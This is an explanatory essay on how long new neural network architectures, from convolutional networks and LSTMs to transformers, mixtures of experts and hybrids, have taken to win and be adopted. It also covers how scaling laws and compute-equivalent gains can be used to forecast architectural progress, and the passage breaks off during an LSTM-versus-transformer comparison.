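# How long new neural network architectures take to reach their full value, and how to forecast architectural progress

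## What is a neural network architecture, and when has it reached its full value?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using its own stored values, called parameters. During training, the network makes predictions about a batch of examples, and an algorithm then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The architecture, which people choose before training, is the set of computations the network performs and the way they connect.

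Most recent large language models are based on one architecture, the transformer, introduced in 2017. Researchers constantly propose replacements, but few stay in use. A good one can take years to prove itself better, because its advantage may appear only in expensive training runs or after people have learned to tune it. How long this takes, and whether anyone can forecast it, matters for predicting how fast AI systems will improve.

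A neural network's performance depends on its architecture, training recipe, data and compute. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and reported all four. The architecture of its smaller model included a stack of six identical layers to process the input, with 512 numbers representing each token (a word or piece of a word). The training recipe included the Adam optimizer (a rule for turning errors into parameter changes) and a learning rate that rose for 4,000 steps and then fell. For English-to-German translation, the data were about 4.5 million sentence pairs, and the compute was twelve hours on eight graphics processors. Changing any of the four can affect the final score, so a better score is weak evidence of a better architecture unless the other three stayed the same.

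Data alone can make a large difference. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) but more than four times the training text (1.4 trillion tokens against 300 billion), and it did better on a wide range of tests.

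Strictly speaking, an architecture also includes the number of layers and their width, but these matter less than one might expect. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a wide transformer with 6 layers had a loss (prediction error) within 3% of that of a 48-layer transformer of similar size. People usually use "new architecture" to mean a new kind of layer or connection rather than a change in the number or width of layers.

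### The main architectures and what they cost

The amount of computation an architecture needs depends mainly on the length of the input, n tokens, and the width of the network, d numbers per token. Its speed also depends on how much of that work can be done in parallel, because graphics processors do thousands of operations at once. A design whose steps must run one after another can be slow even if it needs less arithmetic in total.

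A convolutional network applies one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of the input, so each output depends on only a few neighbouring positions. This suits images, where nearby pixels are related. The work per layer is proportional to k·n·d², where k is the kernel's width, n is the number of positions and d is the size of the vector at each position. Doubling n doubles the work, and the layer can process all positions in parallel. Distant positions can influence each other only through many stacked layers.

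The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, led language modelling before the transformer. It processes tokens in order and carries forward a state, a fixed-size list of numbers that summarizes the tokens so far. At each token, small learned functions called gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. Computation is proportional to n·d², so it again grows linearly with input length. But the n steps must happen one after another, which leaves parallel hardware underused during training, and information from the first token can affect the output at the last token only if the state retains it through every update in between.

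The transformer can process all positions in a sequence together during training. Its attention layers compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token. Each layer compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens (in a language model, only the earlier ones), converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A token can thus draw on any of those tokens in a single step. For n tokens and vectors of length d, the computation is proportional to n²·d, so doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons. When generating text, the model must also store a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

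The quadratic term hardly matters for short inputs. Vaswani and colleagues noted that attention takes less computation than recurrence when the input length n is smaller than the model's width d, as it was for single sentences. According to Kaplan and colleagues' operation count, attention's comparisons take n/(12d) times as much computation as the rest of the transformer. The comparisons were therefore negligible at 1,024 tokens, the length used in most of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. In a model of width 4,096, they would match the rest of the computation at roughly 49,000 tokens and take about twenty times as much at a million.

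A mixture of experts replaces a layer's single feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, with many such blocks, called experts. A small gating network picks a few experts for each token, so the model can hold far more parameters than it uses at once. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with such a layer between two LSTM layers. After the same number of passes over the data, it beat the best published LSTM with 6% of the computation. The computation per token depends on how many experts the gate selects, so total computation in these layers grows linearly with the length of the input. A mixture of experts is therefore not a substitute for attention, and many models use both. Kimi K3, a July 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, activates 16 of its 896 experts and about 104 billion parameters at a time, according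 to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

State-space layers and linear-attention layers return to a fixed-size state. Linear attention drops the normalizing step that makes it necessary for a transformer to keep every key. It adds the product of each token's key and value to a single matrix, and multiplying that matrix by a later query retrieves information. A state-space layer uses an update from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which the new state is the old state times one matrix plus the input times another. For both kinds of layer, total computation grows linearly with input length, and the memory needed for generation stays constant. Their updates, unlike the LSTM's, are simple enough to compute for many positions in parallel during training. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the drawback is that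 individual past tokens can no longer be retrieved separately. The speed advantage also begins only at about 8,000 tokens, according to earlier measurements cited in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026).

A hybrid mixes attention layers with these more efficient ones. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention. Compute still grows quadratically with sequence length, but only in about a quarter of the layers. Some hybrids also restrict their attention layers to a window of recent tokens, which keeps memory constant. The more efficient layers also seem to help construct the queries that the attention layers use to retrieve information, according to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026).

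### Measuring one architecture against another

Researchers usually judge a language model by its loss, its average prediction error on text held out of training. The error for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. For transformers, a common approximation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each parameter takes two operations per token to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the 5.76 × 10^23 that Hoffmann and colleagues state for Gopher. For a mixture of experts, the formula includes only the active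 parameters.

A scaling law connects the two quantities. It is a curve that researchers fit to a series of training runs, usually of the form

loss = E + a·C^(−α)

where C is training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute; Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the inherent unpredictability of text. The constant a sets how far above the floor the curve lies, and the exponent α sets how quickly additional compute closes the gap. The exponents are small. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted a curve without a floor, found α of about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

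The formula assumes that the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted loss as E + A/N^p + B/D^q, with N parameters and D tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best N for a fixed compute budget C and finds that it grows as C^(q/(p+q)). With this N, the A and B terms shrink at the same rate when C increases, so the fitted equation reduces to the simpler law above, with α = pq/(p+q).

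*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one experimental regime to another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. These limits matter because the case for a new architecture often rests on extending two scaling curves past the last measured point.

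A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers convert it into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) introduced the compute-equivalent gain to measure the value of techniques that developers apply after training, and other researchers have since used it for architectures. They train the new method with compute C, record its performance, and estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match it. The gain is C′/C.

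Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old architecture follows loss = 2 + 100·C^(−0.1), where C is training compute in FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP its loss is 3.0, and a new architecture reaches 2.9 with the same budget. The old one would need about 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP to match that, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 2.9. The curve is so flat that a 3% lower loss is worth nearly tripling the budget. If the new architecture's formula differs only in having 90 in place of 100, the gain is the same at every budget. If its exponent differs, the gain changes with the budget, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found for the step from LSTM to transformer.

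The baseline also affects the answer. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that matching AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional image classifier, took 44 times less compute seven years later. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training after 62 passes over the data, the figure would have been 30, so about a third of the apparent gain came from how long they trained it.

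### Three milestones

"Full value" has no standard definition. Loosely, an architecture has reached it when larger training runs and better tuning no longer increase its advantage over the design it replaced. Researchers can't observe that moment directly, but they can date three milestones on the way to it.

One milestone is an architecture's first win over a tuned incumbent at equal compute. The transformer came close to this in its first paper, "Attention Is All You Need", which compares systems by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. On English to German, the paper reports a score of 28.4 for the larger transformer and 24.6 for Google's earlier LSTM-based system, at the same estimated 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The scores for other systems came from published work, so how well the incumbent was tuned depended on its builders. The win was also specific to the task and the size of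 the training run. On English to French, the smaller transformer scored below the same Google system, though it used about a fortieth of the compute.

A harder test is whether an architecture wins in the largest training runs of its time. Clean comparisons are mostly unavailable at that scale because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, developers can typically afford to train such models only once. The developer of Kimi K3 trusted a hybrid with a very large run, but we don't know whether a pure transformer with the same budget would have done worse, and no outsider is likely to pay to find out. The evidence for this milestone is therefore usually indirect: a strong model exists, and competitors with money at stake start to copy its design.

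The last milestone is general adoption, when most new leading models use the architecture. Adoption can be counted, but the result depends on how the architecture is defined. Tan and colleagues classify as hybrid none of 6 documented releases from 2022–2023, 9 of 25 from 2024–2025, and 17 of 27 from 2026 up to late September. Their broad definition includes models that only alternate full attention with attention to nearby tokens. They separately list eleven leading open-weight models (models with downloadable parameters), five of which combine attention with linear-attention layers. Hybrids are a minority under this narrower definition, though the two samples differ. Neither sample includes models from developers who keep their architectures secret.

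None of these milestones proves that an architecture has stopped improving. The transformer was five years old when Chinchilla showed that developers had been making their models too large for their data, so every earlier estimate of what a transformer could do with a given budget had been too low. The incumbent architecture also keeps improving, so a challenger that beat last year's version may not beat this year's. Adoption can also reverse. Tan and colleagues record that the developer MiniMax moved from a linear-attention hybrid back to full attention, and later to a mixture of full and sparse attention, in which each token consults only selected parts of the text. Meanwhile, it is hard to tell a challenger that needs three more years of tuning from one that will never win.

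A statement such as "the transformer took two years to reach its full value" has no definite meaning without a named milestone. The first win reflects research and can be achieved on a modest budget. A win in the largest runs also requires someone to risk a very expensive training run, and general adoption requires many organizations to rebuild their software and habits around the new design. Forecasts need a named milestone too. Two people who expect a successor to the transformer in 2028 and in 2032 may not disagree, if the first means a win in a published comparison and the second means the architecture that most leading models use.

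## How long did earlier architectures take to pay off?

Architectures have taken from about a year to more than three decades to go from first publication to general use. Convolutional networks took about 24 years, mixtures of experts about 33, and the transformer two or three. The time needed to refine the architecture explains only part of the long waits. A good design could also look mediocre until the necessary data, computers and training techniques were available.

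Early papers rarely report how much compute the competing systems used. For the older cases, "first win" therefore means beating the best published rival, a weaker standard than winning at equal compute.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks worked early on a small problem. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues) describes a 1989 system at AT&T Bell Laboratories that read digits from US mail. The network had 2,578 independent parameters and learned from 9,840 images of 16 × 16 pixels. It misread 3.4% of the test digits, which its developers considered about the state of the art. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) reports that by 1998 a cheque reader built on such networks was in commercial use, reading several million cheques a day.

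Another fourteen years passed before the design took over the recognition of ordinary photographs. The turning point was AlexNet, which three researchers at the University of Toronto entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Programs in this contest sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counts as wrong if the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. (That equals three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, by the estimate in AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.)

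AlexNet and the 1989 network have the same basic structure, and both learned by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter contributed to the error. They differ mostly in size. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, about 23,000 times as many as the 1989 network. It learned from 1.2 million images, about 120 times as many, and each image contained almost 600 times as many numbers. At six operations per connection per image, the published layer sizes imply that training took about 2 × 10^11 FLOP in 1989 and 5 × 10^17 in 2012, more than two million times as much. Yet the 1989 network trained for three days and AlexNet for only five or six, because computers had become much faster.

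Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) attributes much of the delay to hardware. Ordinary processors execute complicated instructions well, but they fetch data through a narrow channel and handle one instruction at a time. Neural networks mainly need enormous numbers of simple multiplications at once. Engineers did build special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but each new version required custom silicon, which made iterating too expensive. Graphics processors (GPUs), which the video game market had already paid for, solved the problem. In 2007, Nvidia's CUDA software made them much easier to program for other purposes.

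Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton put more weight on data. They call the ImageNet dataset, completed in 2009, "the essential missing ingredient". Most earlier collections of labelled images held only tens of thousands of pictures.

The events of 2010 and 2011 suggest that neither data nor hardware was enough alone. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) recounts that entrants in the first two ImageNet contests had the new data but made only marginal improvements. In 2011 DanNet, a convolutional network from a Swiss laboratory, used GPUs and won four other contests, but these used smaller datasets and the results did not change the field.

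Some components were also missing. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. In a test on small images, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older S-shaped units. AlexNet's developers say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. They also needed dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step. Without it, the network fit its training images too closely and did worse on new ones.

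Lack of interest is harder to measure. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from researchers whose approach later won out, describing people who had doubted it, but it fits with how little the 2011 contest wins changed.

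The last major ingredient, ImageNet, was available by 2009, and AlexNet came three years later. According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent about one of those years adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. The winning contest entry averaged seven networks, two of them trained on a larger set of images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%. Computer vision researchers moved to deep neural networks within a year or two of the contest.

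### The LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. It addressed a defect of earlier recurrent networks, in which the training signal from distant tokens shrank towards zero. The 1997 version still lacked parts that later proved important, including a gate for clearing its state. Without this gate, the state could grow without limit on a long stream of input. Felix Gers and colleagues added one about two years later.

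Speech posed another problem, because the usual training methods required a label for every moment of a recording, and a transcript doesn't show when each sound begins. In 2006 Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification, a training objective that adds up the probabilities of all possible alignments between sound and text. LSTMs trained this way won handwriting-recognition contests in 2009, twelve years after the original LSTM paper. In 2013 Graves, Mohamed and Hinton reported a record on a standard test of recognizing speech sounds, and Google moved its voice search to LSTMs in 2015.

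Translation needed more computation. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le trained four-layer LSTMs to translate English into French, which took about ten days on an eight-GPU machine. Five of these networks combined achieved a BLEU score of 34.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline that used the older statistical approach, according to the lecture slides *Attention & Transformers*. Google put an LSTM translator into service in 2016.

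The LSTM therefore took a long time to pay off partly because components were missing and partly because there was too little compute. How much each contributed is harder to estimate than for convolutional networks, because the design, the training objective and the hardware all changed during the delay. The LSTM was also dominant only briefly. The transformer paper came out in June 2017, less than a year after Google's LSTM translator.

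### The transformer, year by year

Attention was first added to recurrent translators to help them with long sentences. These systems encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-size vector, and their scores fell sharply for sentences longer than about 30 tokens. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave the translator access to every position of the source sentence each time it produced a word. This improved the translator immediately. The same slides report that its BLEU score on English to French rose from 17.8 to 26.8, though the older statistical system was still ahead at 33.3.

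Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network to score each match between positions. In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues showed that a dot product (multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) could compute the score instead. All the comparisons then become one large matrix multiplication, which suits GPUs. Google's 2016 translator still combined attention with LSTM layers. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent layers in 2017.

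These three years, from 2014 to 2017, went into the design. The next three went mostly into size:

- In 2018 OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT each kept one half of the original two-part transformer. Their main novelty was in the training recipe, as they first learned from large amounts of unlabelled text and then adapted to particular tasks. BERT had up to 340 million parameters, against 213 million for the larger transformer of 2017.
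- In 2019 GPT-2 reached 1.5 billion parameters and Google's T5 reached 11 billion. GPT-2 moved a normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, to a different place in each layer.
- In 2020 GPT-3 reached 175 billion parameters. It kept GPT-2's structure, except that some layers restricted attention to nearby tokens.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 14,000 times the estimate for the larger transformer of 2017. Such an increase would normally take far longer than three years, but the hardware for it already largely existed in 2017. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program DeepMind published in October of that year, used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3. But no organization was yet prepared to use that much compute on predicting text. Kaplan and colleagues'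 scaling laws, published a few months before GPT-3, gave OpenAI a quantitative reason to do so.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five years after the transformer. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) that developers spent most of those five years scaling up. This seems right up to 2020 and less so afterwards. Google's PaLM, released in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, used about eight times GPT-3's compute, a large increase but far smaller than the 14,000-fold increase up to GPT-3.

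The more important change after 2020 was in training. In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human demonstrations and ratings of its answers. Human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with similar methods. The eight years from attention to ChatGPT therefore divide roughly into three years of design, three of scaling and two in which training methods and product decisions mattered at least as much as scale.

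Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, dates the "age of scaling" differently, from 2020 to 2025, in a remark quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. The two accounts are compatible because the largest transformer training runs grew fastest before 2020, but only a few organizations were training large transformers then. Most of the industry followed after GPT-3 showed the results of scaling.

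### Mixtures of experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. Their model ran every expert on every input and used the gating network only to weight the predictions, so adding experts increased the computation required. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the selective gate that reduces the computation needed to run large language models, along with a penalty that keeps the gate from always choosing the same experts.

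The 26 years between these two papers are therefore a doubtful measure of delay. Networks in 1991 were small enough to run in full, so skipping parts of them offered little gain. The older idea also had uses of its own in the meantime. *Datasets Over Algorithms*, an Edge essay by Alexander Wissner-Gross, traces IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, to a variant of that idea.

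After 2017, practical obstacles slowed adoption. Developers spread the experts over many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at every mixture-of-experts layer. *Switch Transformers* (2021) attributed the slow adoption to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training. The paper simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert, and presented a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Ordinary transformers were also still improving quickly with size, which probably made developers less willing to deal with these problems.

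Google disclosed in February 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model was a mixture of experts. DeepSeek released V3, a widely copied mixture-of-experts model, that December, and by 2025 most leading open-weight models used the technique. Some developers may have adopted it earlier without saying so.

### Why residual networks won at once

By 2015 computer vision researchers knew that adding layers to a network could improve its accuracy, but that beyond a certain depth accuracy fell. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft trained two plain convolutional networks on ImageNet, and the one with 34 layers had a higher error rate than the one with 18. Its error was also higher on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. The deeper network could have copied the shallower one and passed the result through its remaining layers unchanged, but training failed to find that solution.

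Kaiming He and colleagues added a shortcut that carries the input of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the output. The layers then only have to learn a correction to their input, and can easily leave it unchanged. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network had a top-1 error (the share of images for which its best guess was wrong) of 25.0%, against 27.9% for the 18-layer network. Without them, the 34-layer network had an error of 28.5%, and the 18-layer network 27.9%.

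Residual networks paid off in 2015, the year they were introduced. An entry that included 152-layer residual networks won that year's ImageNet contest with a top-5 error rate of 3.57%. A 19-layer network had achieved 7.5% in 2014, according to a 2016 blog summary of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Within about two years, residual networks were a standard choice in computer vision, and the 2017 transformer used the same kind of shortcut connection around each of its sublayers.

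Residual networks paid off right away because the data, GPUs and software they needed already existed. So did batch normalization, a technique from earlier that year that makes deep networks easier to train. The annual contest provided an immediate public test against well-tuned rivals. The change was also small. A shortcut between layers of equal size adds no parameters and almost no computation, so anyone with a working convolutional network could try it in an afternoon. Most importantly, it fixed a problem that researchers already had at the sizes they could train, so they could see the benefit without larger runs.

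The short lag reflects the idea's timing as much as its quality. If someone had proposed shortcuts for image recognition in 1990, the idea would very likely have taken longer to pay off, because nobody could then train networks deep enough, on enough images, to run into the problem that shortcuts solve.

### Vision transformers

The vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published in October 2020, is an intermediate case. Most of what it needed was available, since the transformer was three years old and ran well on GPUs and Google's own chips. One missing piece was a way to turn an image into a manageable number of tokens. A 224 × 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and comparing each with every other would take 2.5 billion comparisons in every layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treated each patch as one token,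 which reduced this to 196 tokens and about 38,000 comparisons.

The other obstacle was data. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet did worse than residual networks of similar size. When trained on about 300 million images from a private Google collection, the largest reached 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet, using about a quarter of the training compute of the best comparable residual network, which reached 87.5%. (The next section explains why more data reversed the ranking.) Few laboratories outside Google had such a dataset, so most could not repeat the result as published. Better training methods soon reduced the need for data, and by about 2022 or 2023 vision transformers were a common choice for large vision models. Convolutional networks are still used in some settings, particularly on small devices.

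### The dates side by side

The adoption dates in the table are judgments, and each could be a year or two earlier or later. Each date is for the field where the architecture first succeeded: vision for convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers; speech and translation for the LSTM; and language modelling for the transformer and mixtures of experts.

| Architecture | Proposed | First win | In the largest runs of its field | General adoption | Years from proposal to adoption | Main reasons for the wait |
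|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1989 | 1989 (digits), 2012 (ImageNet photographs) | 2012 | 2013–14 | 24–25 | Too little data and compute, unsuitable hardware, missing training techniques, lack of interest |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2021 | 2024–25 | 33–34 | Missing component (a selective gate), little need in small models, then communication costs and instability |
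| LSTM | 1997 | 2009 (handwriting) | 2014 | 2015–16 | 18–19 | Missing components, too little compute |
| Residual network | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | 2016–17 | 1–2 | Almost no wait |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 | 2019–20 | 2–3 | Building larger runs |
| Vision transformer | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022–23 | 2–3 | Too little public data, training recipe |

The three designs from before 2000 took 18 years or more to pay off, and the three from 2015 onwards took three years or less. The field probably recognizes good architectures somewhat faster now, since a new design no longer has to wait for GPUs, large datasets or convenient software. But the table exaggerates the change because it includes only designs that have already succeeded. A design proposed in 2015 can appear in a table compiled in 2026 only if it succeeded within eleven years. Any idea from 2017 that will need two decades, as the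 LSTM nearly did, is still missing.

The starting dates are also uncertain. The 1989 network resembled the Neocognitron, a Japanese design of about 1980 that learned by a different method. *Attention & Transformers* traces the transformer's keys, values and queries to a network that Schmidhuber described in 1991. Counting from that network would lengthen the transformer's lag from two or three years to nearly thirty. People search for ancestors only of designs that won, and with enough effort they can usually find one, so lags measured from the earliest ancestor will tend to be too long.

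### Winners picked with hindsight

The table includes only architectures already known to have succeeded. Most new designs never succeed, so the table can show how long successful designs took but not how long a new one is likely to take. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021), a study of how to design neural networks, notes that researchers proposed thousands of design strategies and building blocks in the preceding decade, but only a handful came into wide use across fields.

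Some of the failures had prominent backers. Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind published the neural Turing machine in 2014. It joined a neural network to an external memory that the network could read and write, and it learned from examples to carry out simple procedures such as copying and sorting. A more elaborate version appeared in *Nature* in 2016. Twelve years after the first paper, neither is in general use. However, the machine's method of reading memory became widely used elsewhere. It compared a key with every stored entry and took a weighted average of the entries, much as attention does.

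Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton introduced capsule networks in 2017. Convolutional networks tend to lose information about how the parts of an object fit together. A capsule network represents each part by a vector that also describes its position and orientation, and uses an iterative procedure to check whether the parts are consistent with the same whole. It had an excellent error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits. Its error rate on small colour photographs was 10.6%, which its developers compared to the first results of convolutional networks on that dataset. Hinton's reputation brought the idea much attention, but it was not widely adopted.

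Including these two failures can change the average a lot, depending on how we count them. Using the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the six successes have a mean lag of about 14 years and a median of about 10. If we add the two failures with the time they have waited so far, 12 and 9 years, the mean falls slightly, to about 13. That is too low, because those two figures are minimums. If we instead assume that neither will ever succeed, the mean is undefined and the median rises to about 21 years. If we also included the thousands of forgotten designs, the median design would never succeed.

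Wissner-Gross's essay has the same weakness. He lists six celebrated advances in AI from 1994 to 2015 and finds that the key algorithm was on average 18 years old, while the key dataset was less than three years old. He suggests from this that datasets may have been the limiting factor. His arithmetic is correct, and the ImageNet story partly supports him. But he chose advances that had succeeded and then looked back for the ingredients of each. This method makes whichever ingredient arrived last look decisive, and he did not measure the age of the hardware, which might have been just as new. He also did not count the large new datasets that led to no breakthrough.

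The record often doesn't show whether a failed architecture was a bad design or an early one. Paul Barham and Michael Isard, two Google engineers, reported in 2019 that existing chips and software ran the operations of capsule networks poorly because chip and software makers had optimized for operations that were already popular. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* raises the related possibility that convention keeps architecture design in a "local optimum", where small changes don't help and large ones aren't tested fairly, but it does not try to prove this.

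Nine years after publication, capsule networks have a striking result on digits and no large application. Convolutional networks were further along at the same age, since they were already being used to read cheques. The LSTM was not clearly further along than capsule networks are now. In 2006 it had a small group of supporters and a training objective that was only just being published, and most of the evidence then would have supported dismissing it.

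## Why does a new architecture's advantage depend on the size of the training run?

A new architecture can match the standard one in a small training run and clearly outperform it in a large one, even if nobody improves the new design in between. This happens when its loss falls faster as compute increases, so the gap between the two architectures widens in larger runs.

For the vision transformer, the cause is fairly clear. A convolutional network has built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the image. A vision transformer has to learn both from examples. When trained on ImageNet alone, the convolutional network does better because its assumptions help more than they restrict. With far more images, the vision transformer overtakes it because it can learn these regularities along with others that convolutions express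 poorly. Similarly, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a larger vision transformer did worse than a smaller one when trained on ImageNet alone, about equally well with 14 million images, and better only with 300 million.

Kaplan and colleagues found a related difference in 2020 when they compared LSTM and transformer language models with equal numbers of parameters, trained on the same text with a context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped benefiting from additional context within about the first hundred tokens, while the transformers kept improving to the end. Because an LSTM's state stays the same size as the text gets longer, a larger LSTM probably gains less than a larger transformer from faint patterns between distant words.

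### A formula for the gain

Suppose that both designs follow the scaling law from the first section and have the same floor E. The part of the loss above the floor, the reducible loss, is then

old design: a·C^(−α)

new design: b·C^(−β)

Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain f(C) by giving the old design a budget of C. The new design reaches the same loss with C/f, so

a·C^(−α) = b·(C/f)^(−β)

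Rearranging gives (C/f)^β = (b/a)·C^α. Taking the β-th root of both sides and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

Only the second factor depends on the size of the run. The gain grows with the budget if the new design has the larger exponent (β > α) and shrinks if it has the smaller one. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and f = (a/b)^(1/α) at every budget, as in the invented example in the first section.

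The curves cross where f = 1. This is the crossover point, the budget above which the challenger beats a well-tuned incumbent, and it equals C* = (b/a)^(1/(β − α)). The formula then takes a simpler form:

f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 − α/β)

For example, if α = 0.08, β = 0.10 and the architectures tie at 10^17 FLOP, the power is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2. Each hundred-thousandfold increase in the budget then multiplies the gain by ten.

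| Old design's budget (FLOP) | Budget the new design needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 0.4 |
| 10^17 | 10^17 | 1 |
| 10^19 | 4 × 10^18 | 2.5 |
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 10 |
| 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 40 |

The new design does worse than the old one below the crossover budget, and its advantage grows slowly above it. At ten times the crossover budget, its reducible loss is only about 4.5% lower, which a difference in tuning could easily hide.

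The formula also gives the length of the delay if we know how fast compute grows. Suppose that researchers take the new design seriously only once its gain reaches 2, which happens at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP. If the largest budgets quadruple every year, they take two and a half years to grow from the crossover point to that level. A laboratory whose budget stays at 10^17 FLOP never sees an advantage.

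With unequal exponents, a new architecture may also never reach its "full value". If its curve stays steeper than the old architecture's, its advantage keeps growing as training runs get larger.

The power in the formula depends on whether C is the old design's budget or the new one's. The first section used the new design's budget, which makes the power β/α − 1. In the example this is 0.25 instead of 0.2, so the gain at 10^22 FLOP is about 18 instead of 10. Both gains are correct, but they compare different pairs of runs. The difference doesn't matter here, but it is large in the estimates below.

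### The LSTM against the transformer

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of unequal exponents in language models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, split into 128-token pieces, with 40 training tokens per parameter. For each architecture, they searched for the best learning rate at 11 widths and used the trend to set the rate for other sizes. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

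They then fitted the scaling law to each architecture's best loss at each budget, with a floor of 1.9 for all of them. The "2017-style" transformer in the table keeps four components that later models replaced.

| Architecture | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| 2017-style transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM has the lowest coefficient, which favours it in very small runs, and by far the lowest exponent. If the fits hold for runs that small, its curve crosses the modern transformer's at about 10^13 FLOP. A current GPU can do that much computation in a fraction of a second, but it is about 50 times the compute used to train the digit reader of 1989. A transformer proposed alongside the LSTM in 1997 might therefore have shown little advantage on the computers of the time. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that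 LSTMs were also more efficient than transformers at small scales in speech recognition.

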